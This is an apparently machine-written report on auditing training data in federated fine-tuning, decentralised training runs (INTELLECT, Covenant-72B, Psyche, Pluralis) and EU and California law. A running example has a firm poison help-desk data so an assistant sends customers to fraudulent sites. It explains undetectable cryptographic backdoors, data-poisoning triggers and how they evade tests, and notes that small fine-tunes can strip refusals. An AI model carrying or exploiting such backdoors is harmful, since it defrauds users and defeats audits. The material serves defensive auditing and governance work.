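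The method also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the model they were made from, even though the examples only resembled the hidden behaviours. This is promising for the appliance firms because the coordinator wouldn't need to know the trigger. It could write 200 replies that send customers to unfamiliar websites and see whether the assistant learns to do this unusually quickly. It would still have to suspect this kind of fraud, though. An assistant trained on honest replies with many links to repair pages might also learn quickly, so the coordinator would need a similar, trustworthy model for comparison. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

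### Backdoors that no test can find

A model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect, if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's decision on any application by slightly altering the application. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

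There are two main theorems, which differ in what the tester can see:

- *The tester can only send inputs and look at the answers.* The trainer can then add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on this assumption.
- *The tester can see all the weights and the training data.* This theorem covers a much narrower class, networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random features, in which training adjusts only the final weights. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The trainer follows the agreed procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers.

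The first theorem relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A hidden part of the classifier checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes the answer if it does. If only one in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid for a given input, a tester who tried a billion random signatures every second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding a valid one.

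If the firms don't trust whoever trained their model, whether the coordinator or the company that made the base model, testing it with questions can't assure them that it has no backdoor. More training might not remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but further training of the usual kind leaves it unchanged. Repeating the training steps to check them wouldn't expose the second kind of backdoor unless someone other than the trainer had supplied the random numbers.

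The theorems have much less bearing on a dishonest firm that only contributes examples. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the rule defining the trigger can't have cryptographic protection if it reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Training a model to recognise the trigger is a way of learning the rule, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a working detector. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

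But Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, while the appliance firms' coordinator has none. Contributors to a federated run also send weights, not just examples, so the proof doesn't cover everything they could do. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems don't cover everything either, because they assume that one party controls the whole training, whereas a coordinator averages each contribution with the others.

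Testers can find many ordinary backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, testing candidate phrases and ranking them by effect recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the candidates must include the trigger. Three methods that built a phrase step by step from the model's gradients never recovered it.

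Most ordinary misuse also doesn't involve undetectable backdoors. If a model helps anyone who asks for malware, that behavior doesn't depend on a secret key, so testers can expose it with a list of harmful requests.

### Which firm was responsible?

If a test shows that the assistant sends customers to the fraudulent site, the coordinator will want to know whose data caused this. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) discusses the same problem among hospitals. If nobody can see the data, it may be impossible to hold the responsible hospital to account or to deter others, and the developers may have to withdraw the model everywhere. *ProToken* (2026) points out that an answer may come from the base model's knowledge instead of any contributor's data.

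Inspecting each firm's update can be misleading, even if the coordinator has all of them. *FedAttr* (2026) deals with licensed documents that carry a watermark, a statistical pattern that a model picks up in training. When the researchers tested single updates for the watermark, they wrongly flagged more than 57% of those trained without the documents, because the shared model already carried the pattern from earlier rounds. *FedAttr* therefore estimates each contributor's own effect, even under secure aggregation, and combines the evidence from several rounds.

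The most direct approach is to leave one contributor out and train again. If H is the rate of bad behaviour in a test, the effect of firm i is

H(all ten firms) − H(all firms except i)

With ten firms, retraining without each firm's data in turn takes ten more runs, each on nine tenths of the data, so the extra computation is about nine times that of the original run. Training results also vary by chance, and if the coordinator does every run three times to average this out, it needs 33 runs instead of 11.

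Even then, the method can miss every firm responsible. Suppose three firms each push the model's behaviour by 0.6 in a bad direction, and the model misbehaves once the total exceeds 1. The total is 1.8, and leaving out any one of them still leaves 1.2, so the model misbehaves in every run and no firm seems to make a difference. Leaving out two at a time would reveal the problem, but it would take 45 runs, one for each pair.

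If the coordinator is sure that only one firm's data cause the harm, and that they do so whichever other firms' data are included, it can save a lot of work by repeatedly halving the group. It trains a model on five firms' data, tests it to find out which half includes the harmful data, and then splits that half in the same way. This takes at most four runs, which together use less data than one full run.

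All of these methods work best at a fine-tuning service that still has the files. In a federated run, the dishonest firm could use clean data when training was repeated, just as it could in a trial run. A coordinator that had saved the updates could recalculate one round's average without that firm's update. It couldn't do this for the whole run, because from the second round on, the other firms started from a model that the dishonest firm had already influenced.

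### Models with removable parts

*FlexOlmo*, developed by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), avoids the retraining. Each data owner trains an expert alongside a fixed copy of the public model, which keeps the separately trained experts compatible. Removing an expert removes all influence of its owner's data. When Ai2 removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

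If the appliance firms' assistant were built this way, the coordinator could test the effect of leaving out each firm with ten tests and no training. It could even test all 1,023 combinations of experts. With the 330-request list, that would mean 337,590 answers, a large but feasible number. It could also test each firm's expert before accepting it, but experts that pass a safety test alone can still fail when combined. Ai2's results include a harmless parallel on some benchmarks, where no single expert did better than the public model but the combination did.

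A version of the design with three experts needed 2.5 times as much computing per answer as an ordinary model from the same series. Ai2 also gave each expert 50 billion tokens of further pre-training, far more text than a help desk produces. Small adapters that stay separate would be more practical for 500 examples per firm, and other researchers have explored them for the same purpose.

### A new model after every round

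A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. Developers routinely fine-tune models after release, as *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes, and each round of training, including one meant to fix a problem, creates a new model to test.

A federated run of 100 rounds produces 100 shared models. If the coordinator tested all of them with a method that gives false alarms 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. It could instead save every model but test only the last. If that one failed, it could test the earlier models to find the round in which the bad behaviour first appeared. In a run where only three of the ten firms take part in each round, this might narrow down the suspects.

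If the firms then fine-tune their own copies, for example to add a new product range, there could be ten more models that the coordinator hasn't tested.

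## What changes when training is spread across sites and has no central provider?

Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to find and stop, but doesn't by itself hide the data. A company can use computers in ten cities and still keep every example in one file, and a group of strangers can train on text that anyone can download. The ten appliance firms are harder to audit than either, because each holds data that nobody else can read.

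### One company or many strangers

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates the work. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a language model that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on computers from 30 providers.

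Large companies spread training runs across sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues put the biggest runs of 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use. Spreading a run this way changes very little for a data audit. The company still chooses the data, holds all of it and owns the finished model, so an auditor can make the same demands as if the run took place at one site.

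The organisers of a decentralised run can't see what happens on other people's machines, but the training data may be unusually easy to inspect. INTELLECT-1 trained on five public collections of web text, code and mathematics, and Prime Intellect published the mixture. Anyone could therefore run a detector over the trillion tokens, which are too many for a person to read.

The location of the computers also doesn't determine who owns the data. If the ten appliance firms all trained on machines rented from the same cloud company, in one building, their data would still have ten owners.

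### How DiLoCo works

In ordinary training on many processors, the processors exchange their results after every step. Over a home internet connection, one such exchange could take tens of minutes for a model with billions of weights, while the training step itself takes less than a second in a data centre. DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, gets around this by exchanging results rarely. Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe how they used it:

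1. Every site starts with the same model and has its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps. INTELLECT-1 used 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes.
3. Each site works out how its weights have changed since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these changes. This typically took under two minutes when all the sites were in the United States, and nearly eight when they were on three continents.
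5. Every site applies the average to the weights from the start of the round, along with part of the movement from earlier rounds, which is known as momentum. All sites now have the same model again, and the next round begins.

This differs from federated averaging only in its use of momentum. Suppose four sites raise a weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so that the average change is 0.1. If the weight rose by 0.08 in the previous round and half of that carries over, it now rises by 0.14. Momentum usually speeds up training, but a harmful change also keeps altering the weights for several rounds after its sender has left.

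Exchanging results every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic by a factor of 100. INTELLECT-1 also sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, for a total reduction of 400 times. Its processors spent 83% of the time training, even with sites on three continents.

DiLoCo works the same way whether the sites' training data comes from one company's file or from ten owners who have never seen each other's data. But it gives an observer little to examine, because each site trains unobserved for 38 minutes between exchanges and then sends a change that combines the effects of 100 steps.

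### What open projects check

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of INTELLECT-1 approved its contributors. Newer projects admit people they don't know, so they need a way to tell honest work from faked or harmful work.

Covenant-72B is a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text by at least 70 participants. Anyone with at least eight powerful processors of a certain type could join. Covenant AI, the company behind the project, prepared the text and assigned each participant a share. In every round, a program called Gauntlet scored participants' updates to the model and chose up to 20 of them, 16.9 on average. To score an update, Gauntlet applied it to the model and measured whether the model then predicted sample texts better. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement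 on other text. If the model improved more on the other text, the participant got a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's update or ignored their assignment. The system also scaled the updates so that no single large one could dominate the average, which is a form of robust aggregation.

Gauntlet is a working check on whether an update came from particular data, but it depends on Covenant AI having a copy of all the text. The coordinator of the appliance firms has no copy of their help-desk replies, so it couldn't make the same comparison. Like the test by Choi and colleagues, Gauntlet can't establish that a participant used *only* the assigned text. If the organisers had assigned harmful text, Gauntlet would have given the best scores to the participants who learned it best.

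Covenant AI fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens outside the network, so the participants also had no part in the stage that most shapes a chatbot's behaviour.

Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-2, has 32 billion weights and was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. According to Prime Intellect's announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, anyone could contribute computers. The technical report, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), describes how volunteers' machines produced the attempts, validators checked them, and other machines trained the model on those that passed. The validators used TOPLOC, a method that checks whether an attempt came from the agreed model and is much faster than producing the attempt again. This catches contributors who fake their work but doesn't evaluate the tasks or the scoring, which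 determine what the model learns.

SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) reports that Prime Intellect was running a cloud platform for customising open models by July 2026. Customers of such a platform again deal with a provider, which could in principle make the same checks as other fine-tuning services.

Nous Research has used its network, Psyche, for fine-tuning as well. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model with 36 billion weights that the company fine-tuned across 24 Psyche nodes, starting from an open model by ByteDance. The company trained a second version conventionally, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests.

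Psyche's designers want participants to repeat some of each other's work and compare the results. As in other checks that repeat training, the comparison has to allow for rounding differences. On Psyche, it also has to allow for slight differences between the nodes' copies of the model. An attacker could stay within this margin and shift the model a little at a time. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which introduced the network, calls practical verification "still an open problem".

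Even a perfect comparison would show only that a participant had trained correctly on the data it received. Nous Research advertises that Hermes 4.3 beat all popular models on RefusalBench, which tests how willing a model is to help with requests that other models refuse. Whether people welcome this willingness or find it dangerous, the company chose it, and checking the 24 nodes' calculations would not have flagged it.

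The newest of these runs, Pluralis-8B, has the most thorough admission checks. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. A program called the Authorizer can check whether a machine is powerful enough, runs unmodified software and can be reached by other machines, and who is responsible for it. The software check is meant to stop participants from poisoning the model, but it is hard to make reliable because contributors control their own machines, just as a dishonest firm can switch off a detector on its own device.

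Pluralis-8B also divides the model into seven stages, and each contributed machine holds only one of them. The company Pluralis runs the first stage, where the text enters, so contributors receive only numbers computed from the text. The text in this run was public. If it had been secret, contributors could have helped train a harmful model without seeing any of the training text, and would have had little reason to report it.

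| Model | Weights | Training data | Computers | What the project checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens, public | 30 approved providers | Whether each machine still responds |
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | The model's own attempts at tasks | Open to anyone | Whether attempts came from the agreed model |
| Hermes 4.3 | 36 billion | Fine-tuning data chosen by Nous Research | 24 nodes | Psyche's design: whether repeated work gives similar results |
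| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens, assigned by the organisers | At least 70 participants | Whether an update improves predictions, above all on the assigned text |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens, public | 330 contributed machines and the company's own | Hardware, software, connection and identity |

### Who could stop or correct such a run?

For now, the organisers of a distributed training run usually still control it. Pluralis gives each machine a short-lived credential and can exclude a machine by not renewing its credential. The company's own machines also ran the last stage of the model and did all the averaging, so the run could not have continued without them. Covenant AI's system chose which updates counted. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralised yet, and the two runs from 2026 don't change that.

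Psyche goes further because its coordinator is a program on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The program keeps the list of participants, provides the random numbers that determine who trains on which data, and starts each phase of the run. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the runs as coordinated "with no human intermediary". People still make the important decisions. Nous Research picks the models and the data, and it planned to screen the providers of computers during the test phase and open the network later, according to its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*.

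If a future network had no such company behind it, an authority that wanted to end a run would have to find enough of the participants and persuade or force them to leave. Kryś and colleagues discuss this as the "no off-switch" problem. The features that protect a run from crashes also protect it from a partial shutdown. Pluralis-8B continued through 607 departures, and Covenant-72B always had more participants than places, so others could quickly replace those who left. Sudden losses can still set a run back, as when four of INTELLECT-1's 12 machines disappeared at once and the team had to return to a saved version of the model.

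Saved versions also let organisers correct a model. If they discover that someone poisoned it in the third week, they can return to the version from the second week and train again. But they lose everything the model has learned since, and they have to know when the poisoning began. Covenant AI published its intermediate and final versions, so outsiders can test them, but nobody can recall the copies. Pluralis, by contrast, aims to build a model that no single participant ever holds in full. An auditor could still query such a model, but would need the cooperation of participants from every stage to examine its weights.

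National borders make all this harder. Suppose the appliance firms are in Germany, Brazil and Japan, and their coordinator is in Canada. A Canadian authority could demand the updates or order the coordinator to stop, but it couldn't search a firm's computers in Japan. A Japanese authority could inspect a Japanese firm's 500 examples, but not a German firm's. No single authority could examine all 5,000 together, and some harm arises only from the combination. If Canada shut the coordinator down, the firms could appoint a new one elsewhere and continue from the last shared model, since each has a copy. INTELLECT-1 used machines in five countries, but its data were public, so an authority in any of them could have examined the whole collection.

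### Private data and less concentrated power

The people who build these systems want no one to have full control of them. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that as training gets more expensive, a few companies and governments come to control the most capable models, which creates a risk that someone will seize or misuse them. They hope pooled computers could one day outdo any single company's data centres, and cite the Bitcoin network's growth from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years. Kryś and colleagues also see collectively owned models as a possible protection against economic and political disempowerment.

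They are less optimistic that decentralised training will catch up. Large companies can adopt any technique that makes it more efficient, and they have far more processors. Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is impressive for a model trained over the internet, but far behind the best open-weight models of 2026.

The other main benefit is access to data whose owners won't hand it over, such as conversations and recordings from cars. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have an advantage here, and that it could also produce models better suited to local conditions and make cooperation between countries easier. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B provide no evidence of the data advantage, since they used public data. The drug companies' fine-tuning of OpenFold3 provides some, but Apheris coordinated it.

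These benefits affect auditing differently. Open runs on public data take some power away from large companies, and outsiders can still inspect the training data. Runs on private data could produce more useful models, but auditors lose the easiest check, which is inspecting the data. An organiser could compensate with stricter admission checks, a central validator or a right to inspect, but each of these restores some of the central control that participants wanted to avoid.

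Kryś and colleagues suggest asking how much risk decentralisation adds to what already exists, and take no position on whether it is good or bad overall. For most harmful uses it probably adds little at the moment, because good open-weight models are freely available. That would change if companies stopped publishing them and decentralised projects became the main source of powerful models without a provider.

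### Dividing a large run among small sites

Some laws and proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets stricter duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such rules are easier to enforce if large runs need large data centres, which use too much power and space to hide. Rahman (2026) used a simulation to test whether large runs do need them in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, and found that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed threshold using sites too small to require registration under any proposal. At ordinary broadband speeds, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as at a single site.

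This forecast goes well beyond what anyone has done. Rahman based it on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, none larger than 16 billion weights. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 5% of the EU's threshold. Rahman thinks the extra cost makes such a scheme unattractive today, but that developers might pay it if they faced strict limits.

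He recommends several countermeasures together:

- *A register of chips.* Owners would report when they buy, sell or scrap AI processors. Because a divided run is less efficient, it needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to keep them all off a register. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by how quickly they answer a signal, but most chips already in use can't do this.
- *Rewards for whistleblowers.* Hundreds of sites need many people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might talk. This works without new technology. A single country's programme would have trouble reaching people who work for a foreign government, however.
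- *Inspections at short notice.* The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear sites from 2011 to 2022. Evidence at one site could expose the others, but inspectors would have to visit several at once, since a run may survive the loss of a few.

Investigators could also look for unusual purchases, as they do in money laundering cases. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to help less, because almost all of it is encrypted.

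### What chip tracking says about the data

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that governments focus on computing because large training runs need visible infrastructure, states can restrict the sale of advanced chips, and anyone can count operations. None of this is true of data, which people can copy at almost no cost and keep on a small disk.

The tools for monitoring computing measure how much work processors do, so they would give the same readings whether a model was being trained on polite help-desk replies or fraudulent ones. Cloud companies' billing records list who used which processors and for how long. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise it. Chips that keep a tamper-resistant count of their own operations could take up to four years to develop and another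 four to become common. Even the amount of work is uncertain at present, because the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures without an independent technical way to verify them.

A standard formula estimates the number of operations in a training run:

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. The content of the tokens doesn't appear in it. If the dishonest appliance firm replaced 50 of its replies with poisoned ones of the same length, C would stay exactly the same.

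The formula also shows how little computing fine-tuning needs. Suppose that the ten firms' 5,000 examples have 400 tokens each, and that training goes through them five times. That makes 10 million tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights,

C = 6 × 8,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

which is a millionth of what Covenant-72B took and about one 20-millionth of the EU's threshold. Even the strictest proposal that Rahman considers, a ban on fine-tuning above 10²³ operations, would allow a job 200,000 times as large. One modern data-centre processor, running at 40% of its top speed, could finish the firms' job in about 20 minutes.

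A register of every large computing cluster in the world would miss fine-tuning done on a single processor. It could help show who trained the base model, because that took far more computing. Someone can then use a small training file to change how the model behaves, and the only evidence may be in that file, the update or the finished model.

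## Who must answer for the data, and what could rules require?

The EU's AI Act probably makes nobody answerable for the ten appliance firms' 5,000 examples. The company that made the base model must document its own training data, but the firms' fine-tuning is far too small to give them the same duty. Data protection law makes the firms responsible for the personal details in their files, but it doesn't require anyone to look for poisoned replies.

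### Who counts as the provider of a model

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, with some exceptions, if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train.

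Under the guidelines, if a consortium has several organisations develop a model and then places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which is above the threshold, so Covenant AI would probably be its provider if it offered the model commercially in the EU. By the standard formula, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations and Pluralis-8B about 2.6 × 10²², so both are below the threshold.

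The ten firms start from someone else's model, so a different test applies. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The new provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it.

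When the firms upload their files to a service, it may be unclear who is modifying the model. The European Commission considers control over the weights an important factor and gives fine-tuning through an online interface as an example. A company that trains its own model on customers' files and keeps the weights might therefore count as the modifier. The customers' versions would then count as later stages of the company's model, and its existing duties would cover them. The Commission wants to decide this case by case.

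### A third of the original computing

The formula for training operations, 6 × N × D, makes the one-third test easy to apply. Fine-tuning leaves the number of weights N the same, so only the tokens D matter. A modifier crosses the line when

D(fine-tuning) > D(original) / 3

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion. The ten firms' five passes through their examples come to only 10 million. In operations:

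- original model: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³
- a third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
- the firms' job: 4.8 × 10¹⁷

The job would have to be 500,000 times as large to reach the threshold. If the firms made five passes in each of 100 federated rounds, they would still reach only 1/5,000 of it. Training an adapter takes about a third less computing because the program doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights. Even Covenant AI, which fine-tuned on 14.8 billion tokens, used only 1.3% as many as in pre-training.

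Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. The lower threshold is about 70,000 times the compute of the firms' fine-tuning job.

The amount of computing used is a poor guide to harm, though, since fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. The European Commission set the threshold to spare ordinary modifiers, and expects few of them to reach it for now. Because the one-third criterion is only indicative, one could argue that a small job that strips out a model's refusals also changes its systemic risk significantly. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states the criterion more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. Neither document is binding, and only the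 EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

For the most advanced models, some responsibility seems to stay with the original provider. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. That suggests the provider should foresee the possible effects of smaller modifications, including the loss of refusals. It could plan for these effects in general terms, but it wouldn't see the firms' data.

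### What a public summary would reveal

If the firms did exceed the threshold, they would have to fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For private data sets that are not publicly known, the form requires only a general description, such as "customer-support text in German and Portuguese, containing personal data". Providers give the amount of text as one of three ranges, the smallest being under a billion tokens. They also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content.

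Fifty poisoned replies would not show up in such a summary. The European Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. Its AI Office checks whether providers have filled in the form correctly, but not whether they used a particular text. The section on user data excludes data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for specific purposes, so a fine-tuning service doesn't have to describe its customers' files there.

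Many companies have been slow to publish even this much. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. They could assess five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed.

The Commission could not impose fines then, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a missing summary. Later that month, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model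 itself.

### What else applies in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for safety components in certain products. A help-desk assistant probably falls outside these rules, but it must tell customers that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious.

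One new EU rule applies however little computing a model took. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban also covers companies that market a system without reasonable safeguards against such use. The one-third criterion would not exempt a group that fine-tuned a small model for this purpose and put it on the market. But an authority would have to find the system first, since the ban doesn't give anyone a new way to inspect the training data.

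If the assistant gives dangerous advice about wiring, product liability may matter more than the AI Act. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries and damaged property, but not money lost on a fraudulent repair site, for which customers would have to rely on other national law.

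### Two California laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

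Someone who fine-tunes another company's model counts as a "frontier developer" under SB 53 only if they use that much computing themselves. The ten firms' job would have to be about 200 million times as large to qualify. As enacted, SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to inspect training data, and it has no rules for files that customers upload to a fine-tuning service.

Another law, AB 2013, fits the firms' case better because it has no computing threshold. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* explains that the law applies to companies that materially change a generative AI system for public use, including by fine-tuning it. They must post a high-level summary of their data sets, with the sources or owners, the approximate number of examples, and whether the data include personal information. If Californians can use the assistant, the firms may have to disclose the ten owners and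 the total of 5,000 help-desk replies. An investigator would then know whom to ask, but the summary would not show which replies were poisoned.

### Does data protection law forbid an audit?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, who handle it on a controller's behalf. When firms upload files to a fine-tuning service, they are normally the controllers and the service is their processor. Article 28 requires a contract that lets the controller audit the processor, including by inspection. It doesn't help the service audit the firms' data, because it gives the service no right to inspect the firms.

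In a federated run, the ten firms and the coordinator may be joint controllers if they decide together on the purpose and the method. Never seeing the data doesn't exempt the coordinator, because the Court of Justice held in a 2024 case about IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, that a joint controller need not have direct access to the personal data. Joint controllers must agree on who is responsible for what. Each can be liable to an injured person for the full damage from unlawful processing, unless it proves it was in no way responsible. An honest firm therefore has a legal reason to want its partners audited.

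The likely division of responsibility looks like this:

| Arrangement | Provider under the AI Act | Responsible for personal data under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | The base model's maker, unless the modification passes the threshold | The firms as controllers, the service as processor |
| Federated fine-tuning | The same; above the threshold, usually the coordinator | The firms, probably jointly with the coordinator |
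| Open run from scratch | Usually the organiser, if the model is general-purpose | Whoever chose the data, if they contain personal details |
| Separately trained parts | Whoever markets the combined model, if it is general-purpose | Each owner for its own data; whoever joins the parts may share responsibility |

The GDPR also limits what an auditor can do. Customers gave their names and addresses to have a dishwasher repaired, so the firms need a legal basis for training on this data and must check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Looking for tampered examples is closely connected with training a safe assistant, and the GDPR requires controllers to keep data secure and show that they follow the rules. But an auditor could not keep the files to look for sales leads, or read more personal details than the audit requires. The firms could remove names first, or run the audit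 on sealed hardware so that nobody reads the files.

Sending data abroad needs a further justification. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, access from another country can count as a transfer even if no file moves. A coordinator in Canada could often receive a German firm's examples, because the EU recognises Canada's privacy law for commercial organisations as adequate. For many other countries, the parties would need standard contract clauses and a risk assessment.

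Some countries are stricter. China's Personal Information Protection Law requires companies that handle large amounts of personal data to store it in the country and pass a security assessment before exporting it. It also forbids them from giving such data to foreign courts or law enforcement without approval. Yet the law requires companies to audit their own handling of personal data regularly. A local auditor could examine a Chinese contributor's file and send only the result abroad, as long as it contained no personal data.

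Regulators' guidance on federated learning doesn't treat audits as forbidden. In their joint report, the Spanish and EU data protection authorities list among the difficulties the lack of any check on the data as a whole. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warns in its guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that model updates may indirectly expose personal data. An auditor who collects only updates may therefore still have to follow data protection rules.

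In October 2026 the ICO took the position that a finished model may itself fall under data protection law if someone could extract personal details from it or use it to single people out, according to Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI*. The fine-tuned models that reproduced details from Enron emails might meet that test. The ICO acknowledged that current training practices make compliance technically difficult and said it was raising this with the government.

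The EU's July amendments explicitly allow providers and users of AI systems to process personal data, including sensitive categories such as health data, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, Mayer Brown reports. The amendments do not give similar permission for detecting poisoned data, though doing so would remove some legal doubt. The EU was also still negotiating changes to the GDPR in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

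Data protection law thus mainly determines who may look at the data, where, and how much of it they may see. It most obstructs an audit that would bring all ten files together in one country, which is also the audit most likely to reveal harm that comes from combining them.

### Six possible rules

Lawmakers could require more than current law does, or the firms could agree to more among themselves. The main options would catch different things:

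| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on identity | Invented members and repeat accounts | A dishonest firm under its own name | Paperwork; people without documents lose access |
| Contracts with a right to inspect | A poisoned file, if the inspector recognises it | A file swapped before the inspection | Negotiation; the risk that trade secrets leak |
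| Records of each contribution | Nothing by itself, but they help trace the source later | Harm that nobody notices | Storage; the records may contain personal data |
| Independent auditors in each country | Poisoned examples in a single file | Harm that arises only from the combined data | A few hours of reading per firm, plus fees |
| Information sharing between providers | Work divided among several services | Fine-tuning on private machines | False reports and disputes over confidentiality |
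| Release only after tests | Lost refusals and other faults the tests cover | Backdoors with an unknown trigger | Delay, and a new test for every version |

Identity checks are the most obvious remedy for false names. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Identity checks would have made it harder to open the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found. They wouldn't stop the dishonest appliance firm, because the other nine already know who it is.

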